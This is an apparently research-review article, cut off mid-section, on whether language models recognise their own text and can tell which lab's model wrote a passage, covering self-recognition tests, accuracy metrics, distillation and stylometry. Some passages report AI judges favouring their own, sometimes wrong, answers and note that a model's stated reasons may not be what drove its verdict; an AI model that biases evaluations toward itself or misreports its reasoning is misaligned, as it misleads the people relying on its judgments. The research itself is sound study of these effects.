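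When models had to pick their own text from a pair, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 rating points by which the identifier outranked the other author. On the fitted line, the average model picks its own text about 60% of the time against an equally rated rival, 75% against one rated 100 points lower, and 45% against one rated 100 points higher. The models also answered almost the same prompts with the question changed to which text was better. In pairs, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised that text as its own, depending on the type of text.

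The ratings alone explain much less, about a quarter to a third of the variation in each model's accuracy. Most models still did better than chance against equally rated rivals. In pairs, 21 of the 23 configurations with ratings did so (a few models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning), 17 of them by a statistically clear margin. With single texts, 19 did, all by a statistically clear margin. This is good evidence that some recognition remains after accounting for quality, though a rating describes a model's average quality and not that of a particular text. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length or for whether the answers were correct.

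The amount that remains varies a lot between models and formats. These are estimated accuracies against an equally rated rival, with 50% as chance:

| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B, without reasoning | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, without reasoning | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 56% | 50% |

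Qwen and Gemini seem to need a second text for comparison. GPT-4.1 always named itself in Bai and colleagues' test. St. Amand and colleagues gave equal weight to a model's own texts and everyone else's, so a model claiming every text as its own would score exactly 50%, but GPT-4.1 scored 60%. A strong favourite answer can evidently hide a model's ability to recognise some of its own writing.

These differences help explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Those who showed models pairs of texts, or compared a model's text with a human's, tended to find recognition, while those who used single texts by several strong models tended not to.

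Length can also produce false recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the model could often distinguish its texts from other models', partly because its own were longer. When they trimmed all the texts to the same length, most of that ability disappeared, though the model could still distinguish its own texts from human ones. The base version also used length, but it attributed the longer text to another source, so it did worse before the trimming.

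### Does recognition cause preference, or preference recognition?

The quality heuristic also complicates the common worry that AI judges recognise their own work and favour it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) looked at harmful self-preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, and found a correlation of 0.63 between favouring an answer and recognising it. The paper takes this as support for the idea that recognition drives the preference. But a judge that mistakenly thinks an answer is good might both favour it and claim it for that reason, which would produce the same correlation.

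An experiment by St. Amand and colleagues gives better evidence that recognition can cause preference. They trained three models to recognise their own texts, without training them to prefer anything. When later asked which of two texts was better, the models chose their own more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. The effect may be much weaker in models without this training. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research on self-preference and describes the effect as real but small, inconsistent and mostly due to style. It cites a comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

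### Evidence that doesn't depend on a name

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) avoided the problem of favourite answers by not asking models for a name. Instead, they measured how uncertain a model was about each next word as it read a text. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. One model writing especially predictable text wouldn't explain this result, because all five would then have been most certain when reading that model's answers.

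The effect was almost absent in base models and in models of about 2 billion parameters, and it grew with size. So post-trained models do respond differently to their own writing, but it is less clear whether they can use this difference when asked who wrote a text. G. and Lindsey found that models could also report when someone else had written the opening of their reply, but that they did so through a different internal mechanism. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) separates models' own summaries from human ones by applying a classifier to the models' internal activity, but a classifier can find information that never affects the models' output.

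*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports the clearest positive result from a direct question. Llama 3.1 70B read about 30 one-sentence summaries of each kind and gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own, and close to zero for human ones, so it wasn't simply claiming everything. But it was about as confident about summaries by its own base version, and about others that it had not produced in the normal way. It also gave only a 5% probability to summaries it had written while playing a pirate, compared with 89% for those written as a librarian. The model seems to recognise the usual voice of an AI assistant rather than the texts it wrote.

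*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, tests whether models can find changes to their own writing. One model writes a story, the same model or a different one alters part of it, and the first model has to find the altered part. Six frontier models did this better than chance, although their accuracy depended heavily on which model had made the change. Repeating a favourite name doesn't help in this test, because the answer is a location. An inconsistency in style might still reveal the altered part, and a reader could notice one without recognising either model's writing.

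A model can also tell who wrote a text in a chat without relying on style. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in the model's own turn, the user's turn or the system prompt, and asked the models who had written it. Seven of 25 open-weight models correctly claimed the text when it was in their own turn and disclaimed it elsewhere. They were reading the labels that mark each speaker's turn, so the result doesn't show whether they could recognise their own writing in an unlabelled document.

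None of these experiments required a model to name another model's family. On that task, the best evidence that some models do more than repeat a favourite name comes from the test by Desai and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 98% on texts from the three big labs. Other 2026 models still mostly answer "OpenAI" or "Anthropic".

### What a sound test should report

The invented identifiers below all read the same 900 texts, 200 of them by GPT models.

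| Identifier (invented) | "GPT" answers | Correct | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "GPT" | 900 | 200 | 100% | 22% | 0.36 |
| Answers "GPT" at random for half the texts | 450 | 100 | 50% | 22% | 0.31 |
| Answers "GPT" only for the clearest cases | 50 | 45 | 22.5% | 90% | 0.36 |

Of the identifiers compared, only the one that answers "GPT" just for the clearest cases is useful, yet it has the same F1 score as the one that ignores the text. Ranked by recall alone, it would come last. Its precision sets it apart from the others, so test results should include precision for every family, next to that family's share of the texts. If the two are equal, the identifier's answer gives no information about whether a text came from that family.

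Researchers should also publish the full confusion table for a test, including the "Cannot Identify" answers and any that didn't follow the required format. For the GPT models in Choi and colleagues' study, that table would show whether they recognise a family or repeat a favourite answer.

Finally, researchers should report how often the identifier gives each name. Readers can then calculate how accurate it would be from habit alone, and only accuracy above that baseline is evidence of recognition. To get the baseline, they multiply each family's share of the texts by its share of the answers and add up the results. In Choi and colleagues' test, an identifier that answers "GPT" 80% of the time and "Mistral" 20% of the time would be right 20% of the time without reading the texts (0.80 × 2/9 + 0.20 × 1/9).

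For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on others' texts. Using it can change the conclusion. When Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked five models whether they had written a piece of code, ordinary accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, while balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%.

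## Which families are recognised today, and why are others missed?

Most models of 2025 answered "GPT" or "Claude" regardless of the text. By November 2026, the best models could recognise texts from three labs almost perfectly, but they still missed most texts from other labs. The evidence comes from Desai and colleagues, who tested five identifiers on texts by 34 models from 11 labs.

The 34 targets came out between September 2024 and October 2026. Each wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds at its default settings. For a news article, the target received only the topic and length of a real article from October 2026. For an op-ed, it received a brief with a topic, a question and a date. After a few refusals, 2,542 texts remained. The median story had about 2,000 words, the median op-ed 1,000 and the median news article 900. The identifiers therefore had more text to work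 with than in Bai and colleagues' test, where the longer texts had about 500 words.

An identifier read one text at a time, with no writing samples and no web access. Before answering, it listed the features that pointed to each model. For ten labs, the lab score is also a family score, because all of the lab's targets belonged to one family. Google is the exception. Two of its five targets were Gemma models, so an identifier that called a Gemma text "Gemini" still got the lab right.

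### Three labs and the rest

| Identifier | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Right lab, all texts | Right tier, all texts | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
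| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Fable got the lab wrong on two of 973 texts from the three large labs, both just over 500 words long. When it got the lab right, it also named the right tier about two thirds of the time, but the exact model less than a fifth of the time.

The "other eight" column hides large differences between labs. These are the shares of each lab's texts for which the three best identifiers named the right lab:

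| Lab | Targets | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | 4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Google (Gemini, Gemma) | 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 4 | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Mistral | 1 | 92% | 64% | 73% |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 4 | 57% | 21% | 7% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | 51% | 37% | 23% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 41% | 34% | 15% |
| Cohere (Command) | 1 | 21% | 13% | 4% |
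| Zhipu (GLM) | 4 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok) | 1 | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| MiniMax | 3 | 2% | 0% | 1% |

The figures for Mistral, Cohere and xAI are uncertain because each depends on a single model and at most 75 texts. For example, Fable's 21% for Cohere has a 95% interval of 14% to 32%.

The three best identifiers all did slightly worse on their own lab's texts than on those of the other two large labs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never recognised a DeepSeek text. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, accuracy was far higher in-family than out-of-family. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only one of the five models that did best on its own lab's texts, identifying 83% of OpenAI's, 68% of Anthropic's and 32% of Google's, but it also named OpenAI for most texts overall.

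The results are similar in other languages. When the same 34 targets wrote op-eds in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish, Opus named the right lab for 98% of those from the three large labs and 16% of those from smaller labs, compared with 99% and 18% in English. The largest drop was in Hindi, where it recognised only 8% of the smaller labs' op-eds.

### How the mix of targets sets the score

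Fable's overall accuracy of 59.9% is an average of two very different rates, and the weights come from the choice of targets. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI built 13 of the 34 targets, which wrote 973 of the 2,542 texts, or 38.3%. The other 61.7% came from the remaining eight labs. So Fable's overall score is

0.383 × 99.8% + 0.617 × 35.1% = 38.2% + 21.7% = 59.9%

With the same two rates, the score could be almost anything between 35% and 100%, depending on the mix of texts. It would be 93% if 90% of the texts had come from the three large labs, and 53% if each of the 11 labs counted equally. The 35.1% also depends on the mix, since the test had five Qwen models and only one from Mistral.

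The same arithmetic explains the gap between Fable and Opus. Fable leads by about 10 percentage points overall, and more than 9 of those points come from texts from the smaller labs. On texts from the three large labs, the two are nearly equal.

Precision depends on the mix even more. When Fable answered "OpenAI", it was right only 39% of the time, although it recognised every OpenAI text. It gave that answer 776 times, 300 times for OpenAI's texts and 476 times for others, nearly all from the smaller labs. Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote 30% of the texts and the smaller labs wrote 10%. Fable would still call about 30% of the smaller labs' texts "OpenAI", but there would be far fewer of them, and the precision of that answer would be

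0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10 × 0.30) ≈ 91%

A user who gets the answer "OpenAI" from Fable therefore needs to know roughly how common the smaller labs' models are where the text was found. Fable's less common answers are safer, since it was right 79% of the time when it named one of the eight smaller labs, even in this test.

### Two identifiers that still repeat a name

GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of the texts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 99%. The rates below, derived from Desai and colleagues' published precision figures, show how informative these answers are.

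| Identifier | Answers "OpenAI" for OpenAI's texts | Answers "OpenAI" for all other texts | Answers "Anthropic" for Anthropic's texts | Answers "Anthropic" for all other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 21% | 99% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 26% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 26% | 99% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83% | 70% | 68% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 60% | 63% | 40% |

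Sol answered "OpenAI" almost by default. Its "Anthropic" answers were much more informative, and its rare "Google" answers were right 73% of the time. Overall, Sol was right 23% of the time. Random answers in the same proportions would have been right about 12% of the time, so Sol did recognise something.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 11.1% of the time, slightly less than the 11.7% expected from random answers in the same proportions as its own. It had some ability to recognise Claude, but its errors on GPT cancelled that advantage. It named OpenAI about half as often for OpenAI's texts as for other labs' texts, so its answer of "OpenAI" is weak evidence that OpenAI did *not* write the text.

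It is unclear why Sol does so much worse than Fable, Opus and Argon. All four ran at medium reasoning effort, and Sol is as good as the others at telling AI prose from human prose. Evidently, a model can be capable in general without having learned what each lab's writing looks like.

### Exposure and the knowledge cutoff

The simplest explanation for the gap between large and small labs is exposure. A model whose training data contained a lot of text by Claude and very little by Command A should find Claude easier to recognise.

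Choi and colleagues found that accuracy was 33.8% for targets released before the identifier's knowledge cutoff and 14.9% for later ones, which fits this explanation. But they did not hold the family constant, so the older targets may have been easier for other reasons. A model always comes out after its own cutoff, so if the study included models reading their own texts, those readings all counted as "later". Accuracy on them was often high, which would have raised the later figure and made the overall gap smaller than the gap for other families' texts.

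In the 2026 results, Fable and Opus named the exact model much more often for older targets than for newer ones. Fable did so for 64% of texts by the three oldest targets, which came out before mid-2025. For the seven from the second half of 2025, the published figures imply about a quarter. For the 24 released in 2026, Fable was right about one text out of 1,792. Opus was right for about half of the texts by the three oldest targets and none by the 24 newest. When the identifiers missed, they tended to name an older model from the same lab.

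An identifier can't name a model that is absent from its training data, so a knowledge cutoff explains part of this. But eight of the 24 newest targets were out by the end of May 2026, before Fable's June cutoff, and Fable still failed on practically all of their texts. Desai and colleagues conclude that recognition depends on how long a model has been public. That makes sense if a model's outputs, and discussion of them, take months to spread across the web. A model released shortly before the cutoff would then appear in the training data too rarely for an identifier to connect its name with a style.

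Recognising the lab doesn't require exposure to the particular model. Fable named the right lab for every text by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which both came out months after its training cutoff. It could do so only if new GPT and Gemini models still write somewhat like the old ones.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, measured how much of a family's style survives from one version to the next. They built ATLAS, a trained classifier that works by prediction. It starts from one pretrained language model and learns a small adjustment for each family, so that the adjusted model predicts that family's texts well. To attribute a new text, ATLAS goes through it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and compares how probable each family's version found that token. For family *k* and token *t*, the quantity it compares is

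log p(token *t* | the tokens before it, adjustment for family *k*)

A family scores 1 on a token if its version gave that token the highest probability, and scores lower the further its probability was below the highest. ATLAS averages these scores over the text and picks the family with the highest average. The cap of 1 prevents a few unusual words from deciding the answer.

Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, using texts of 90 to 220 words. These are its accuracies, with 20% as chance:

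| Test texts | ATLAS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same versions and same kinds of text as in training | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text (patents and Stack Exchange answers) | 98.0% |
| New versions of the same families | 84.3% |
| Both new | 74.3% |

ATLAS scored almost as well on new kinds of text, but 15 percentage points lower on new model versions. A classifier built with Sun and colleagues' method dropped further, from 99.6% to 72.0%. A family's style therefore stays recognisable when the developer releases new models, but it drifts, so an identifier with out-of-date knowledge should gradually get worse.

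It is harder to show that exposure explains why identifiers recognise some labs and miss others, because the training data of the leading models is secret. Desai and colleagues note that the three large labs also have the largest market shares, according to Pangram, which makes AI-text detectors. They also found a clear effect of exposure for human writers, whose output is easier to count. Fable named the Reddit account behind 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, and 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts. If exposure has the same effect for models, the labs whose models have written the most public text should be the easiest to recognise.

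Two of the smaller labs don't fit that account very well. Cohere's Command A is one of the three oldest targets, but Fable recognised only 21% of its texts. Mistral Large 3 is nine months younger, and Fable recognised 92%. Either Mistral's texts are more common in the training data, or Mistral's style is more distinctive. One target from each lab isn't enough to tell which.

### Distillation

The second explanation is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Some models write like another lab's models because their developers trained them this way. An identifier that attributes a student's text to the teacher's lab is wrong about who made the model, but may have recognised the style correctly.

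The results for successive releases from the same lab are suggestive. This table gives the share of texts for which each identifier named the right lab:

| Target | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 57% | 3% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% | 51% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
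| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 87% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 80% | 53% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89% | 68% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | September 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 67% | 59% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 15% | 9% | 0% |

Fable recognised most texts by Kimi K2.6 but none by Kimi K3, which came out three months later. All three identifiers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.7, MiniMax M3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash to GPT.

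These mistakes partly match the public accusations of distillation that Desai and colleagues collected. US agencies report in a joint advisory that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled Claude models and GPT-5. Anthropic reports that Moonshot ran a campaign to extract Claude's outputs between May and July 2026, and that Zhipu ran one for 17 days in June and July, shortly before it released GLM-5.3. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

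An accusation of distillation is a poor guide to how a model will write a short story. Anthropic reported more exchanges from Alibaba than from any other lab, and said that Alibaba used them to distil Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7. Yet Fable recognised 89% of Qwen3.6 27B's texts as Alibaba's, which suggests that distillation on that scale does not always pass on a style. A developer may want a teacher's skills at coding or security work without its prose, and Anthropic specifically mentions cyber capabilities in Zhipu's case. Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter.

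A better test of the mechanism uses students whose teachers are known. Ko and colleagues gave ATLAS the outputs of publicly available distilled models and checked which source model each one most resembled. ATLAS matched every student to the right teacher, even when students of the same teacher had different base models. A teacher's style can therefore survive distillation and outweigh differences between the students' base models. This makes distillation a plausible explanation for Kimi K3's style, though it can't show that Kimi K3 acquired its style that way. A model could also pick up some of Claude's style from web pages that Claude helped to write.

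### Inherited style or a famous name?

Identifiers could also attribute Kimi K3 to Claude without detecting any resemblance. They have to give an answer even when they don't recognise a text, and "Claude" is an obvious guess for a well-written one. The release dates fit this explanation. Fable's cutoff is June 2026, and every smaller-lab model that it recognised in more than half of the texts came out before then. Its accuracy on Kimi and Qwen may have collapsed because the new models were unfamiliar, rather than because their style was new.

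Desai and colleagues argue that an identifier that recognises a lab's earlier models should recognise the next one unless the style has changed. This argument holds for GPT and Gemini, whose newest models Fable recognised perfectly. It is less convincing for Kimi, because an identifier that only weakly recognises a family might fail to recognise it after a small change in style. It can't be applied to GLM or MiniMax, since Fable recognised few texts from any of their releases.

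They therefore looked at the reasons the identifiers gave. They used these to list the traits, such as dry wit, that an identifier mentions at least twice as often for Claude as for other labs' models, and checked how often it mentioned those traits for texts it wrongly attributed to Claude. It mentioned few of them for most of the smaller labs' models, which suggests that it fell back on a famous name. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were the exceptions.

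Opus attributed 88% of Kimi K2's texts to Claude and Argon attributed 93%, nearly as many as for Kimi K3, but both cited far more of Claude's traits in K3's texts. This is only moderate evidence that K3 inherited its style, because a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its answer.

The stylometric check is stronger because it doesn't use the identifiers' judgement. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and Desai and colleagues used one of its standard measures, Burrows' Delta. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 other features, such as semicolons, question marks and sentence length. They then converted each count to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that kind of text. The distance between two models A and B is the average difference across the 166 features:

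Δ(A, B) = (1/166) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(A) − *z*ᵢ(B)|

In theory, two models with identical habits would have a distance of 0, but when Desai and colleagues split one model's texts into two random halves, the halves were about 0.2 apart. The measure works well on models from the large labs. In every kind of text, each GPT, Claude and Gemini model was nearest to another model from its own lab.

The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, except Qwen3.8 27B, were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest model of a large lab. Those labs' earlier releases were all at least 0.27 away. By this measure, the newest models are almost as close to a Claude or GPT model as a model is to itself. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were nearest to Claude, and the new Qwen and MiniMax models were nearest to GPT. The identifiers had divided them the same way.

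Stylometry can suggest which family a model resembles, but it can't establish which model its developer copied, or whether the developer copied anything. For example, on news and op-eds, MiniMax M3 was nearest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out more than a month after M3. The test included only four GPT models, and not GPT-5, the one named in the advisory.

A general trend could also have produced the resemblance. Clark and colleagues found in 2026 that recent models from several labs write in a similar, information-dense style, with features such as long strings of nouns. Desai and colleagues removed the part of each stylistic feature that six measures of density could predict, then recalculated the distances. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still nearest to a GPT model. But Kimi K3's shift towards Claude shrank to 48% of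 its original size, and GLM-5.3's to 71%. The shifts towards GPT hardly changed. About half of Kimi K3's shift from its predecessors towards Claude may therefore come from a style that many new models share.

The fallback answers also track stylometric similarity. Across the models from outside the three large families, the closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's, the more of its texts the identifiers attributed to Claude. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Desai and colleagues conclude that most misattributions reflect real similarities in style. This seems to conflict with their finding that the identifiers cited few of Claude's traits in most of the texts they attributed to Claude. The two findings are compatible if an identifier that can't recognise a family picks the most similar famous one, even when the resemblance is slight. Kimi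 K2 would be an example. Opus and Argon rarely recognised it as Kimi and usually called it Claude, while Fable named Moonshot for 57% of the same texts.

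## Which features give a family away?

The best identifiers of 2026 can recognise GPT, Claude and Gemini from a single text, but a correct answer doesn't show which features of the text led to it. Those features might include the model's wording and punctuation, the way it reasons, what it refuses to do, or the values it favours.

In their 2025 experiment, Choi and colleagues compared all of these except refusals. They measured how well identifiers recognised other families from each kind of evidence, and scaled the F1 scores to make the kinds comparable. GPT was easiest to recognise by its style and reasoning, and its preferences helped much less. Claude stood out more for its preferences than other families did. Llama was recognisable mainly by style, and DeepSeek by reasoning and preferences.

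The scaling obscures how low the original scores were. Identifiers from other families correctly named only 1% of Llama's texts and 1% of DeepSeek's, so the results for those two families mean very little. The datasets and prompts also differed, so a gap between "style" and "reasoning" may instead come from the difference between news summaries and mathematics problems.

### Wording and punctuation

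Desai and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the three large families write. Desai and colleagues grouped the features that each identifier had listed into profiles, using only texts that it had attributed to the right lab. A feature had to appear in the identifier's notes for at least a quarter of a lab's texts of one kind, such as news, and much more often than for any other lab. This table combines the profiles by Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon:

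| Family | Short stories | News articles | Op-eds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Aphorisms, sparse dialogue, one-line paragraphs | Hedged claims, open admission of gaps in the evidence, no comma before the last "and" in a list | Aphorisms, hedged claims, balanced contrasts |
| Claude | Recurring images, quiet endings, clauses joined by repeated "and" | Reactions from several sides, polished quotations, spaces around dashes | Dense and accurate detail, a fair hearing for the other side, a crafted last line |
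| Gemini | Stacked adjectives, clusters of sensory detail, italics | Stock names for invented people, a dateline, dramatic adjectives | Clichés and intensifiers |

The three best identifiers also all associate curly quotation marks with GPT and a mixture of curly and straight ones with Gemini.

The news articles are especially revealing because the targets received only a topic and a length, so they had to invent facts or stay vague. GPT tends to point out missing information, while Gemini makes up named sources and quotes. This difference is more about how readily a model invents details than about style in the usual sense.

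A profile lists the features an identifier mentions, which may differ from the features it uses. Claude Fable 5.2 and Argon cite punctuation more than twice as often as Opus does, yet Opus recognises the three large labs' models as well as Argon does.

Researchers can measure how much each kind of feature contributes by changing the text a trained classifier sees. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on replies to 799 open-ended prompts by eight models, each from a different family. They then repeated the test on altered texts. For the "stripped" version, they cut words from the beginning and end and removed all formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emojis. For the "paraphrased" version, a language model rewrote the whole reply. The table shows how often the classifier named the right model. Random guessing would be right 12.5%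 of the time.

| What the classifier used | Original | Stripped | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, then stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Statistics on vocabulary and grammar | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| The words and letter sequences themselves | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| An embedding (a numerical summary of the content) | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
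| All of these together | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Word choice is the strongest single clue, and a classifier that uses it alone is almost as accurate as one that uses every feature. Layout and punctuation are enough to identify about half of the texts, but removing them lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on words and letter sequences by only 12 percentage points. That classifier was still right more than half of the time after the texts were fully rewritten and all punctuation was removed.

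This test included only one model per family, so it can't show whether a habit belongs to the family or just to that model. A second test suggests that related models share many habits. When Modarres and colleagues used the classifier to tell two Llama models apart, it was right only 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reasoning patterns

The reasoning that models write out before they answer is also distinctive. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) collected 44,662 reasoning traces from 12 models in six families and sorted the openings of sentences into seven types of move, such as backtracking ("wait, no"), starting a check ("let me verify") and stating a requirement ("we need to"). All 12 models made all seven moves, but in different proportions. Kimi models stated requirements unusually often. Two Claude models and Grok 3 Mini devoted more of their reasoning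 to restating the facts and the question. The Qwen models had almost identical profiles.

A classifier trained on these traces named the right model 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Many of its mistakes were between models in the same family, so its accuracy at naming the family must be higher. For example, it confused Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21% to 26% of cases.

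The classifier most often confused a Llama model with a Qwen model, both of which DeepSeek had distilled from its own R1. It attributed 41% of the Llama model's traces to the Qwen model. The two have different base models but the same teacher, so they seem to have picked up the teacher's way of reasoning.

The classifier used 117 features describing the sequence of moves and 8,000 based on the wording of phrases. Part of its success therefore comes from wording, and Lee and colleagues' overall figure doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of feature. The result also may not fully apply to conversation, where a partner usually sees only the final reply and not the working behind it.

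Prompted identifiers did much worse with finished solutions. For every family except GPT, Choi and colleagues' identifiers scored lower on mathematics than they would have by always naming that family, so there is little reason to think they recognised GPT by its reasoning.

### Refusals

There is very little direct evidence on refusals. Choi and colleagues told identifiers to consider whether a reply to an election question avoided a controversial topic, gave several views or took a side. But this was one of eight things to consider, and they report no separate result for it.

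The texts tested by Desai and colleagues included no refusals. Their 34 targets should have written 2,550 texts, but eight are missing because a model refused. Those refusals came from four models at four labs: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5. Requests for stories, news and op-eds rarely give a model a reason to refuse, so the test provides little evidence of how refusal habits differ.

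Barkhordar and Thapa found by accident that GPT-5, when asked whether it had written a given program, declined to answer 5% to 10% of the time, usually on the grounds that it couldn't know. DeepSeek-V3 failed to answer a few times, but only because it produced repetitive nonsense. GPT-5's habit might help identify it, but this is one model's response to one unusual question. A proper test would send the same borderline requests to several models from each family and check whether refusals are more alike within families than between them.

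### Alignment preferences and favourite subjects

The evidence that families differ in their values is better. For example, the 2025 stress tests contrasted Claude's emphasis on ethics with GPT's emphasis on efficiency. Some of Claude's traits in the 2026 profiles also concern its stance more than its wording. In op-eds, it concedes a point to the other side before countering it, and in news it stays balanced and non-partisan.

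It is less clear whether identifiers can use these differences. Choi and colleagues' finding about Claude depends largely on the dataset of moral situations, where other families' identifiers gave about half of their correct "Claude" answers. This implies that these identifiers were right for about a third of Claude's moral judgements and about 7% of its other texts. A third is above chance, but the identifiers may have answered "Claude" more often whenever the subject was ethics. That tendency would also explain why preferences seemed to help so little in identifying GPT.

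Families also differ in what they write about when given no subject. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open-weight models short openings such as "Actually," and let them continue. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Llama wrote literature more than anything else, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, while GPT-OSS did so in less than 0.05%.

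Kwon and Zou then trained a classifier on embeddings of these texts. It picked the right family from four options 80.4% of the time and the right model from 16 options 49.6% of the time. When it got the family right, it still picked the wrong model in almost four cases out of ten, most often one that differed from the right model only in size. This is good evidence that related models write most often about the same subjects.

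An identifier will seldom see those subjects, though. Kwon and Zou had to leave out the formatting that normally marks the input as a chat, because with it the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The direct way to test an identifier's stated reason is to change the feature it mentions and see whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this for judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the first language models. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts that mentioned one, then asked again. At most four of Opus's verdicts changed, about as many as when they reran the original texts. The date was evidently not decisive, though Opus might have relied on it if the other clues had been weaker.

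DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, changed 30 of its verdicts on whether the ideas in a text came from a person when the years were altered, compared with 11 when it reread the unchanged texts. So a date can noticeably affect a weaker identifier's verdicts.

Desai and colleagues also compared the explanations that Opus, Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol gave for about 2,850 texts. Any two of these models reached the same verdict at least 96% of the time, and they mostly cited the same evidence. They agreed less about which evidence was decisive, with an overlap of 0.54 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because several features were each enough to decide the answer, or because the models are poor at reporting which one did.

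Writing out reasons can still affect the answer. When Sol had to list its evidence first, it improved from 84% to 95% at spotting a person's ideas behind AI-written prose, but its accuracy at judging who had written the prose did not change. Explanations are best treated as suggestions about what to test. For lab identification, a good test would be to remove the spaces around Claude's dashes and see whether the identifier still answers "Claude".

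### When the longer program beats the judge

Barkhordar and Thapa ran a test of this kind on computer code. Twelve models wrote solutions to 257 short Python problems. A judge then saw two solutions to the same problem, along with the names of the two models that wrote them, and had to pick the one written by a given model, so random guessing would be right half of the time.

Barkhordar and Thapa compared the judges with simple rules that need no language model, such as always choosing the longer program. Other rules were based on type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes and returns) or docstrings (short descriptions at the top of a function). The table shows some of the results. The last column gives results after most of the surface style was removed from the programs.

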